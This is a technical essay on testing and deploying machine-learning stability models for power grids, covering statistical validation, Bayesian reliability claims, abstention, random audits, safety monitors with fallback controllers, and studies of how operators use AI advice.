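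The textbook approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 77% to 103%. It is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 100%, so engineers should use the exact method.

The same calculation applies to published results. TabPFN, the general-purpose model tested by Arowolo and colleagues, detected 58.9% of states with the rarest kind of instability. If that figure came from a single test set with about 120 such states, the interval would be roughly 50% to 68%.

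Demonstrating a high detection rate takes many failures. If the true detection rate is 99%, the probability of detecting n failures without a miss is 0.99^n. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so if a model detects all 299, engineers can claim a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. At a base rate of 0.5%, they would have to simulate about 60,000 random states to find that many failures, which takes 3.3 hours at 0.2 seconds each. If the model misses one, they need 473 failures and about 95,000 states. Showing 99% detection for each of three failure types would take 299 failures of each type without a miss.

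The intervals assume that each failure is an independent random draw. If the 20 failures come from four stormy evenings, with five nearly identical states from each, the test is closer to four independent trials than to 20. Failures found by active learning or another targeted search aren't a random sample either, so engineers shouldn't compute a plain detection rate from them.

Engineers also need to keep the test failures separate from those they used for training or for choosing a threshold. Even then, if they try many versions of a model on the same 20 test failures and report only the best result, they will probably overstate that version's detection rate. A version with a true detection rate of 80% has a 21% chance of detecting at least 18 of the 20 failures, or 90%.

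### What a test without failures can show

Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. The limit of about 3/n, which appeared earlier for random simulations, comes from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure probability that the test can't reject at 95% confidence:

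p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This bound makes very strict targets almost impossible to verify by running a system. To show that a system fails less than once per billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 identical copies running at once, the test would still take 340 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using an even stricter target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. One copy of a system that just met this target would run an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

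They also considered fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program they examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Retraining a grid model on each failure it misses would face a similar problem, because the remaining failures become harder to find.

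In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that developers of the most critical software didn't usually demonstrate rigorously that it met its numerical targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

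Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (three divided by the human death rate) without a death.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 32 years. They warn that slow systems usually need more time per input, and that someone must check every answer.

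A pre-fault stability model may fit this exception. If it assesses a fault every 30 minutes, one wrong answer per billion hours means one in two billion assessments. To demonstrate that rate, engineers would need to test the model on six billion simulated states without an error. At 0.2 seconds per state, this would take 38 years of processor time, or about 33 hours on ten thousand cores. Few models would pass. The simulator's errors are a bigger obstacle than computing time, because a pass would show only that the model agrees with the simulator on states from the assumed distribution.

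The target should also account for how often the fault occurs. If it occurs once every ten years, regardless of the grid's state, it would occur in one of the invented model's missed states about once every 5,000 years. On a grid with 1,000 such faults, this would happen about once every five years.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The 3/n rule ignores the evidence that engineers usually have about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses this evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference could too, but it requires a complete prior, which gives the plausibility of every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that people can rarely justify a complete prior, and that the choice of prior strongly affects the result when a test produces few or no failures.

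They instead ask for two simpler statements. One is the probability θ that the system already meets an engineering goal, meaning that its failure rate is at most ε. The other is a tiny lower limit on the failure rate. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p (where p is greater than ε) is at least:

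θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n ]

This worst case assumes that a good system only just meets its goal and that a bad one is only slightly worse than the claim, so the two are as hard as possible to tell apart.

Zhao and colleagues set a goal for self-driving cars of being 100 times safer than human drivers. A company that is 90% sure its car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, to claim with 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver. If the company is only 10% sure, it needs 476 million miles.

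On a grid, the trials would be test failures and the claim might be a miss rate of at most 1%. With a goal of 0.1%, the same formula gives:

| Evidence before the test | Failures that the model must detect without a miss |
|---|---|
| None (the ordinary calculation) | 299 |
| 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | 83 |
| 10% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | 569 |

Strong prior evidence considerably reduces the amount of testing needed, but an ultra-strict target is still hard to verify. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, ε, because the prior statements give no reason to believe that the system is better than ε.

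The result depends on the evidence for the 90% prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from verifying a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and can stop the car if the main system fails. Assessors of older kinds of safety software could sometimes argue that the program had no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out this argument for self-driving cars because they depend on imperfect machine learning. A surrogate trained on a handful of failures has the same weakness, so a 90% prior would be hard to justify for the surrogate alone. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that the expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong".

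CBI can also require more testing than ordinary methods once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues supposed that 43 deaths had happened and calculated how many miles would support a claim that the death rate was 20% below that of human drivers. The ordinary method gave about 5 billion miles, while CBI gave 79 billion, even with a 90% prior.

Changing the system also weakens the evidence. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the required 69 million miles, and the company is 99% sure that a new version is no less safe. The new version still needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the company is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than the first version did. Retraining a grid model has the same effect, since the new version may miss failures the old one detected.

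The formula also assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that small departures from independence can have a large effect. Their 2026 paper considers an assessor who has some doubt about independence. As the run without failures grows, the assessor's guaranteed confidence first rises and then falls toward zero, because a long quiet period might mean only that conditions stayed easy. A mild winter could mislead grid engineers in this way.

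The same paper shows why records must distinguish missed failures from false alarms. Suppose a safety monitor makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions. Without knowing the type of error, the assessor might calculate that about ten billion more correct decisions would restore the earlier confidence, but knowing the type can raise that number to about ten trillion. This is because the assessor may have thought this type of error almost impossible before the test, so seeing it even once is strong evidence that the system is worse than expected. When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of error types and using the lowest resulting confidence.

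### A form for reporting the results

Salako and Muhammad also give a sample log for a safety monitor in a car. Each entry records the driving conditions, the monitor's decision, the correct decision and the type of any error. It also records whether engineers observed the correct decision or had to reconstruct it. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Grid operators have the same problem when they change the generation schedule after an alarm, so their log should keep the grid's original state for later simulation.

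Laws may require developers to report accuracy, but accuracy alone would not show most of the problems described here. The form below gives what an operator would need to know about the invented model. It assumes that engineers tested the model on 20,000 new random states and that the counts matched their expected values. Such a test takes a little over an hour of processor time. The ranges in brackets are exact 95% intervals.

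| Item | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict whether the grid would remain stable after one specified fault |
| Training data | 500 random states with three failures, all during heavy exports |
| Test data | 20,000 random states, not used for training or for choosing the threshold |
| Source of labels | Ten-second time-domain simulation; no recordings of real faults |
| Base rate | 100 of 20,000, or 0.5% (0.41–0.61%) |
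| Alarm threshold | Probability of instability above 0.5 |
| Overall detection rate | 60 of 100, or 60% (50–70%) |
| Detection during heavy exports | 57 of 58, or 98% (91–100%) |
| Detection during heavy imports with little wind | 3 of 30, or 10% (2–27%) |
| Detection with a line out for maintenance | 0 of 12, or 0% (0–26%) |
| Correct alarms | 60 of 60, or 100% (94–100%) |
| Failures among cleared states | 40 of 19,940, or 0.20% (0.14–0.27%); the model's own figure is 0.1% |
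| Confidence in missed failures | 99.9% for all 40 |
| Tested range | Demand of 20–40 GW, wind output of 0–5 GW, at most one line out |
| Known gaps | Demand above 40 GW; two or more lines out; data centers disconnecting; voltage cascades lasting longer than ten seconds |

The model's figure of 0.1% for cleared states lies below the whole interval, so the test is large enough to show that this figure is too low. The 12 failures with a line out are too few to measure that detection rate precisely, but enough to show that it is probably below 26%. Engineers would have to simulate many more states with lines out before claiming that retraining had fixed the problem.

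## What should a controller do when its model may be wrong?

When a model gives a probability that a fault would make the grid unstable, a controller (a person or a program) can leave the grid as it is, change the generation schedule as a precaution, or run a simulation before deciding. The best choice depends on the consequences of each possible mistake and on how reliable the probability is.

### The cost of each mistake sets the threshold

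Suppose there is no time for a simulation. C_miss is the cost of doing nothing in an unstable state, and C_false is the cost of taking precautions in a stable one. If the probability of instability is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and taking precautions has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Precautions are therefore cheaper when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

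Estimates for rare events are least reliable at such low probabilities. The invented model gives its 99,700 cleared states a failure probability of 0.001, but the true share of failures among them is 0.002. If a miss is 700 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile above a probability of about 0.0014. An operator who relied on the model would therefore take no precautions in any of these states, though one who knew the true share would take them in every state.

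An unstable state does no harm unless the fault occurs, so the threshold should also depend on the fault's probability, q. Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, multiply C_miss by q and C_false by 1 − q. In one of their tests, a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm and q is 0.0002, which gives a threshold of 0.33. Leaving out q would give 0.0001. If a storm raised q to 0.02, the threshold would fall to about 0.005, and operators could apply the new threshold without retraining the model. In the examples below, C_miss already accounts for the probability of the fault.

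With few failures in the data, engineers may know only a range for p. Suppose it lies between 0.0002 and 0.02, a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss costs 1,000, and a simulation costs 0.01:

| Decision | Expected cost if p is 0.0002 | Expected cost if p is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 20 |
| Take precautions | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Simulate, then decide | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The threshold of 0.001 lies inside the range, so the cost rule alone doesn't determine whether to take precautions. Taking them when doing nothing would be better wastes at most 0.8 units, while the opposite mistake could waste 19. An operator who wants to limit the worst loss should therefore take precautions. But always following this policy would mean taking precautions almost everywhere, because showing with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001 requires about 3,000 similar simulated states without a failure.

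Running a simulation avoids this problem if there is time for one. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the best rule for a model that can decline to decide at a stated cost. With the costs in the table, a simulation is the cheapest option whenever p is between about 0.00001 and 0.99. The range from 0.0002 to 0.02 falls inside those limits, so the operator doesn't need a better estimate of p.

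However, the operator could then skip a simulation only if p were reliably below 1 in 100,000, and a model trained on a handful of failures can't establish that. Time usually limits how many states the operator can simulate, so the operator needs some way to choose among them.

### Abstention fails on confident mistakes

The obvious choice is to simulate the states the model is least confident about. This is abstention, which machine-learning researchers also call selective classification.

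In the invented example, even a 99% confidence limit would catch none of the 200 missed failures. Raising the limit to 99.5% would be worse, because the operator would then simulate the 300 correct alarms, which have 99% confidence, and still clear all 200 missed failures.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall of selective classifiers, which can decline to predict, into five parts. One part, ranking error, measures how poorly a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. Reducing the other four would not help a controller much if the ranking stayed the same.

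Abstention can also make a model less accurate on the cases it finds hardest. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* on five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text, each containing a misleading shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. The researchers divided each dataset into groups by true label and shortcut, then let the networks abstain on more and more cases.

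As abstention increased, average accuracy rose in all five datasets, but accuracy on the worst group fell in a set of celebrity photographs and showed mixed results in three other datasets. In the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

Abstaining when confidence is low can make a model less accurate on the cases that remain. Suppose each prediction's score is the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong, and the scores in one group follow a bell curve centred on −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right in 31% of these cases. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, it is right in only 18% of the remaining cases, because most of its correct answers had low confidence. In a group centred on +0.5, the same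 rule raises accuracy from 69% to 82%. Missed failures on a grid would often belong to a group like the first. For instance, the invented model detects only 10% of failures during heavy imports with little wind.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group if they first trained the networks to be about equally accurate on all groups. This training requires group labels, so engineers can't use it for a kind of failure they don't know about.

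Another partial remedy is to set separate error limits for failures and stable states. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) shows how to abstain as rarely as possible while keeping the error rate in each class below its own limit. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* estimates the value of such limits in drug discovery. It gave 1 point for a correct call and subtracted 5 for a wrong one and 0.5 for a laboratory test. Over 1,000 decisions about the rarer class, a model that never abstained scored −1,496. Abstaining with one threshold for all molecules raised the score only to −1,337, because the model still made confident mistakes about the rarer class. Separate thresholds for each class raised it to +220. Like the conformal guarantees described earlier, separate thresholds need enough labelled examples of the rare class.

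### Ranking cases by risk

Cremer and Strbac use risk instead of confidence to decide which cases to simulate. They train one classifier for each fault and calibrate its probabilities on separate data. For every combination of state and fault, they calculate the expected cost of relying on the classifier's prediction. The operator simulates the combinations in descending order of expected cost until the computing time runs out.

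On a six-bus network with one fault, the classifier was wrong in 20 of 1,500 test states, and the operator would have found all 20 mistakes after 59 checks. In a larger test on French grid data with 11 faults, the classifiers were wrong in 1,093 of 16,500 combinations of fault and test state. The first 2,215 checks found 547 of these mistakes, while the same number of random checks would have found about 147. The estimated risk halved after 1,167 checks.

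These results are encouraging, but the labels recorded only whether lines would be overloaded after a fault, not whether generators would stay in step. Cremer and Strbac offer no theoretical guarantee, and they chose the fault probabilities and costs for the French test at random from short lists. When they made every probability or cost estimate ten times too high, the remaining risk rose significantly, although the method still did better than a standard classifier.

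The method also needs probabilities that are at least roughly right. When Cremer and Strbac applied a cost threshold to an uncalibrated classifier, the risk was high. In the invented example, all 99,700 cleared states have the same probability and would therefore have the same estimated risk, so the operator could not use that estimate to choose among them.

### Random audits of confident predictions

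One advantage of choosing states at random is that the result doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If engineers simulate a random 1% of the 99,700 cleared states, the 997 simulations take a little over three minutes of processor time and find two missed failures on average.

An audit of this size leaves about 198 failures undiscovered and has a 14% chance of finding none. It is mainly useful for measuring how often cleared states are unstable. If it finds two failures, engineers can estimate that 0.2% of cleared states are unstable, with a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.7%. This interval is too wide to rule out the model's figure of 0.1%. If engineers repeated the audit on new states every day for 30 days and found 60 failures, the interval would narrow to about 0.15% to 0.26%, which would show that the model understates the risk.

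The failures found also show which states to simulate next. Most would come from evenings with heavy imports and little wind, or from states with a line out for maintenance. If a line is out in 2,000 of the cleared states, simulating those 2,000 would take less than seven minutes and find all 60 missed failures among them.

### Audited N-1 screening

Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, uses random audits to decide how many checks an operator can skip. The method tests whether losing any one line would overload another. Full power flow calculations settle the question, and a fast linear formula serves as the surrogate. For each operating state, a program does the following:

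1. It uses the linear formula to give every possible line outage a danger score.
2. It draws a random sample of outages, regardless of their scores, and runs a full power flow calculation for each.
3. It considers skipping the outages with the lowest scores and gradually raises the cut-off. At each cut-off, it uses the audited outages below it to calculate an upper confidence limit on the share that would cause an overload. It stops when this limit exceeds the operator's budget, α.
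4. It runs the full calculation for every outage above the last accepted cut-off and skips the rest.

With a 15% budget and 90% confidence, there is at least a 90% chance that no more than 15% of the outages below the cut-off would cause an overload. The audit checked some of those outages, so the limit for the unchecked ones is slightly higher. If the audit covered a fifth of them, the limit is 15%/0.8, or about 19%.

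The guarantee holds however bad the danger scores are, because the audit is a random sample from the current operating state. If the scores are useless, the program checks almost everything. The guarantee also holds when a new controller moves the grid into unfamiliar states, which would invalidate a threshold calibrated on old data.

However, even if the audit finds no overloads, an operator who wants 90% confidence needs at least 15 audited outages below the cut-off for a 15% budget. The minimum rises to 45 for a 5% budget and 230 for a 1% budget, the same as for conformal calibration. The program used in the tests chose the audit size from eight candidates, which raised the minimum for a 15% budget to 27.

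Manoharan tested the method on three public networks with a 15% budget:

| Network | Outages per state | Outages that cause an overload | Overloads among unchecked outages | Outages needing a full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 63% | 1.2% | 71% |
| 300 buses | about 268 | 4% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,354 buses | about 1,750 | 34% | 0.3% | 23% or 47% |

The paper gives both figures for the largest network. Only 47% fits its claim that the method saves 29% to 75% of the calculations.

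On the largest network under heavy stress, 1.1% of the outages that the audited method skipped caused overloads. Simpler screens did much worse. When a standard screen skipped every outage that the linear formula rated as safe, 33.5% of the skipped outages caused overloads, and adding a 10% safety margin made no difference. With a threshold calibrated on past data, the rate was 67.1%. In one stressed regime, the linear formula predicted no overload for 97% of the outages, although all of them caused one. Checking the highest-scoring outages, with as many calculations as the audited method used, reduced the rate among the rest to 6.8%, but without any guarantee.

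In another test on the 300-bus network, a new controller minimized cost without considering possible outages, and the share of outages that caused overloads rose from 30% to 61%. A threshold calibrated under the old controller let through 16.6%, slightly over the budget. The audited method let through 4.3% but had to check 84% of outages.

These are good results for a method that makes so few assumptions, but the budget is loose. The N-1 rule allows no violations, whereas a 15% budget could allow 30 among 200 skipped outages. On the 300-bus network in the table, only about 4% of outages caused overloads, so a screen that skipped every check would have met the budget on average. With a 1% budget, the method had to check every outage on the two smaller networks and 76% on the largest.

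This limits its value for rare failures. In the invented example, a 5% budget would allow the operator to skip every state, including all 500 unstable ones. A 0.1% budget would require auditing 2,302 cleared states without finding a failure. That many would contain about 4.6 failures on average, so the program would almost certainly simulate every state, which would be the right decision but wouldn't save any time.

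Manoharan recommends using the method to decide which cases to check first, but not where rules require checking every outage. Operators can also list especially dangerous outages that the program must always check. The guarantee covers only overloads, not voltage or stability, and depends on the full power flow calculation being correct. Manoharan hasn't yet tested the method with a trained learning-based controller.

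The time saved is modest for power flow, since a full check of the 300-bus network takes only about three seconds. It would matter more for time-domain simulation. Cremer and Strbac cite 57 seconds per run for the French grid. At that rate, 268 runs would take over four hours, and a quarter of them would take about one hour.

### Retrieval that abstains without a precedent

A model can also be designed to give no estimate when it has no comparable case. The retrieval method of Cerar and colleagues uses an archive of states whose critical clearing times engineers have simulated. For a new state, it finds archived states in which exactly the same lines are switched on and off, and keeps up to 100 with the most similar voltages and flows. It then averages their clearing times for each fault, giving more weight to closer matches. If the archive contains no matching case for a fault, the method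 gives no estimate and the operator runs a simulation.

This rule depends on the archive rather than on the model's confidence, and the operator can inspect the past cases behind every estimate. But the method offers no statistical guarantee. It also has no limit on distance, so a state with familiar switching but very unusual flows still gets an answer.

The researchers tested it on a simulated 39-bus network with fixed switching and on the ELES records. It produced an answer for almost every combination of state and fault on the 39-bus network, but for only 73% on the ELES grid, or 56% when it used only states recorded earlier, as it would have to in practice. Most switching configurations that recurred did so within a few hours. If the archive stopped growing on a given date, at most 2.84% of later states had a match in it.

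For screening, the researchers sent a state to simulation if any estimated clearing time fell below a threshold or if any estimate was missing. The ELES figures here allow matches with later states, so they are somewhat optimistic:

| Network | Threshold | Unsafe states | States sent to simulation | Unsafe states sent to simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 100 ms | 514 (2.4%) | 1.8% | 70.2% |
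| 39 buses | 150 ms | 2,207 (10.1%) | 10.5% | 90.9% |
| 39 buses | 200 ms | 5,908 (27.1%) | 27.5% | 94.5% |
| ELES | 100 ms | 0 | 40.3% | undefined |
| ELES | 150 ms | 666 (15.2%) | 51.1% | 92.5% |
| ELES | 200 ms | 2,740 (62.4%) | 81.3% | 97.5% |

On the 39-bus network, the method found a smaller share of the unsafe states when they were rarer. At the strictest threshold, it missed about 153 of 514. Abstention couldn't have prevented these misses, because the archive had matches for nearly every state and the estimates were too high. On the ELES grid at the same threshold, the method sent 40% of states to simulation only because they had no matches in the archive, although none were unsafe.

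Abstention didn't improve detection either. At the 200-millisecond threshold, gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many decision trees, found 96.4% of the unsafe states when it sent the same share of ELES states to simulation as retrieval did. Retrieval found 96.8%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Cerar and colleagues also checked whether estimates had smaller errors when they appeared to be well supported by the archive. On the ELES grid, the distance to the nearest match was the best indicator of error. On the 39-bus network, ranking estimates by that distance was slightly worse than not ranking them at all. Agreement among the matched cases was useful on both grids. An engineer should therefore test any such measure on the grid where operators will use it.

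Retrieval and random audits could complement each other. At the 150-millisecond threshold, the method cleared roughly 2,150 ELES states, about 50 of which were unsafe. A random check of 200 cleared states would find about five of the unsafe ones, which engineers could add to the archive.

### Monitors for controllers that act directly

So far the model has only advised. A learned controller that changes the grid itself needs a safeguard that works without waiting for advice. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

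- a complex controller, such as a neural network, that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified within a known set of states
- a monitor that switches to the simple controller before the system leaves that set

The monitor only needs to check whether the simple controller could still recover if the neural network's next action turned out badly, not whether the network is right.

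If the simple controller is slow to act, the monitor must switch to it at a lower flow, which leaves the learned controller a smaller range to operate in. Suppose a line has a limit of 1,000 MW, its flow can rise by at most 15 MW a minute, and the monitor checks it every minute. If the simple controller needs two minutes to start reducing the flow, the monitor must switch at 955 MW, because the flow could rise by 45 MW during the minute between checks and the two-minute delay. If the simple controller needs ten minutes, the monitor must switch at 835 MW.

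This design suits overloads because they develop over minutes and operators can measure them. Manoharan's program could serve as the monitor, checking each operating point that the controller proposes and rejecting any that exceeds the risk budget. Transient instability is much harder to handle this way because the monitor would have to determine in advance whether the grid could survive a fault, which is the slow calculation that the surrogate was meant to replace. If the monitor used the same surrogate, it would make the same mistakes as the controller.

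Cautious control accounts for uncertainty when choosing an action. For example, a controller might accept a schedule only if its predicted stability margin, minus twice the standard deviation, is above zero. Suppose one schedule has a predicted margin of 60 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 50, while a more expensive one has a margin of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Subtracting twice the standard deviation leaves −40 milliseconds for the first and 20 for the second, so the controller picks the more expensive schedule.

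This works only if the standard deviation is realistic. The earlier Gaussian process with a long length scale would have given an unstable state a cautious margin of 66 milliseconds (196 − 100 − 2 × 15), so the controller would have accepted it. The standard deviation may also be so large that no schedule passes, in which case the controller still needs a fallback.

### A competition for controllers that raise alarms

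A learned controller could also hand over to a person when it is about to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to build such controllers. RTE, the French grid operator, organized the competition with EPRI and several universities, and it attracted 100 participants.

Each controller ran part of the simulated 118-bus network for 24 separate weeks, making a decision every five minutes. It could reconnect lines, rearrange substations or change generation. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours. The controller failed if any customer lost power.

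Agents could also alert an imaginary operator and name which of three areas they expected trouble in. To prevent constant alarms, the organizers gave the operator a limited attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, with 35 minutes as the ideal. Failing without a valid alarm carried a heavy penalty. Alarms made up 30% of the total score and running the network cheaply made up 70%.

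The two best agents each kept the power on in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner raised a valid alarm in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four of eight. With so few failures, the winner's true rate of valid alarms could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. In its other three failures, its alarm came too late, ten minutes before the blackout. These failures often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line. Even when the timing was good, the agents often named the wrong area.

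The winner based its alarms on simulation rather than on a neural network's confidence. It used a network to find promising sequences of up to four actions, simulated the best ones, and raised an alarm only if none of them would relieve an existing overload. This avoids some false alarms, but there may be little time left once the overload appears.

Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules with two other agents, one that never acted and one that used simulations to choose its actions. Both failed in all 24 scenarios.

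| Alarm rule | Valid alarms for the passive agent | Valid alarms for the active agent |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus simulated losses of vulnerable lines | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The passive agent's failures were easier to predict because nothing intervened between an overload and the blackout. The active agent solved some of these problems, so many of the alarms were unnecessary and used up the attention budget. Its remaining failures had more complicated causes. More capable controllers may therefore need better alarms as well as fewer.

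The competition was held in 2021, and the organizers concluded that even the winners weren't yet trustworthy enough. It also used a formula in place of a human operator, so the results don't show how real operators would respond to the alarms.

### When the fallback is unsafe or too slow

All these designs assume that something reliable can take over, but simulation may be too slow to do so. The French study cited earlier covered 1,980 contingencies. At 57 seconds each, simulating all of them for one state would take one machine about 31 hours, and finishing within 30 minutes would require 63 machines.

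Cases that need the fallback tend to arrive together, so the average workload can be misleading. When the ELES grid enters a switching configuration that isn't in the archive, the retrieval method abstains on every fault. A storm that takes out several lines could cause this repeatedly, when operators have the least time. Engineers should size the fallback for such periods rather than for an ordinary day.

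Human operators may also have little experience with rare failures. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) write in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that operators must be able to take manual control when a tool malfunctions. But they note that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and that an operator may go a whole career without performing some of the most critical tasks. A controller that handed over only in rare emergencies would give operators the tasks they had practised least.

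Some fallbacks are themselves dangerous. A self-driving car can often stop at the roadside, but a grid has no equivalent, because demand continues and generation must match it. Freezing the last settings may be safe for a few minutes on a quiet night but cause an overload during the morning rise in demand. Disconnecting equipment can protect it but endanger the rest of the grid, as the overvoltage cascade in Spain showed.

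Engineers should test a fallback in the states where it would take over, not in ordinary ones. Suppose a monitor hands over control in 1% of states, and the fallback fails in 0.1% of ordinary states. Multiplying the two gives an estimated failure rate of 0.001%. But if the fallback fails in 10% of the difficult states it receives, the true rate is 0.1%, 100 times higher.

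## Do human operators decide better when shown a model's uncertainty?

A model's uncertainty estimate helps an operator only if it leads to a better decision, which the operator often has to make within minutes. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use AI advice, with participants such as doctors, students and crowdworkers, but studies of grid operators are few and small.

### From a warning to an action

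An operator who receives an uncertain warning has to notice it, judge whether it is credible, check it and act. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps for a simulated grid where losing one line would pull the voltage down to 80% of normal. The operations manual allows 15 minutes to correct a problem this severe.

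The operator traces the problem to a large load with nothing nearby to support the voltage. They find no capacitors, and the nearest generator is offline, so they request that it start. If the voltage would still be below 92% of normal, they disconnect some customers. They also have to confirm that the plan causes no new violations and coordinate it with other people. They have 15 minutes for all of this, including judging whether the original warning was right.

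Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked operators to think aloud in two sessions at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. They propose showing operators several scenarios a day ahead, when forecasts disagree but there is time to compare plans. In an emergency they would show a single plan, because close to real time the forecasts are more certain and operators need one plan quickly. They haven't tested whether this improves decisions.

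Epistemic uncertainty doesn't necessarily fall as an event gets closer, the way forecast uncertainty does. If an operating state resembles nothing in a model's training data, it is as unfamiliar five minutes ahead as it was a day ahead, unless someone has simulated it in the meantime.

### Better trust doesn't guarantee better decisions

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a model more in cases where it is more likely to be right. This can still lead to worse decisions than always following the model. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 high-confidence cases and 60 of 100 low-confidence ones. An operator follows the high-confidence advice and uses their own judgement in the other cases, where they are right 55 times. They make 145 correct decisions, but would have made 150 by always following the model. They would have made 190 correct decisions if they had simulated every low-confidence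 case and the simulations were correct.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI. The paper also reports that when an AI hedged its answers, people accepted fewer of them without becoming more accurate.

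The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who combined 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The researchers measured effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

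| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice therefore helped people on average, but using only the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have worked even better. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. This finding comes from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways, so confidence displays might still help in some settings.

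Two of the tasks show why relative skill matters. The AI was 73% accurate at both. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

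Stability screening is probably like the hotel-review task, because an operator can't tell from voltages and flows whether generators would stay in step after a fault. But an operator can use information about where a model fails. An operator who knew that the invented model misses every failure that occurs with a line out could simulate every state with a line out, without judging individual predictions.

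Newer experiments also find a gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's prediction. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so many probably relied on it too little. Adding explanations left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, although participants became more confident. The study had only about 27 participants, judging from its reported statistics.

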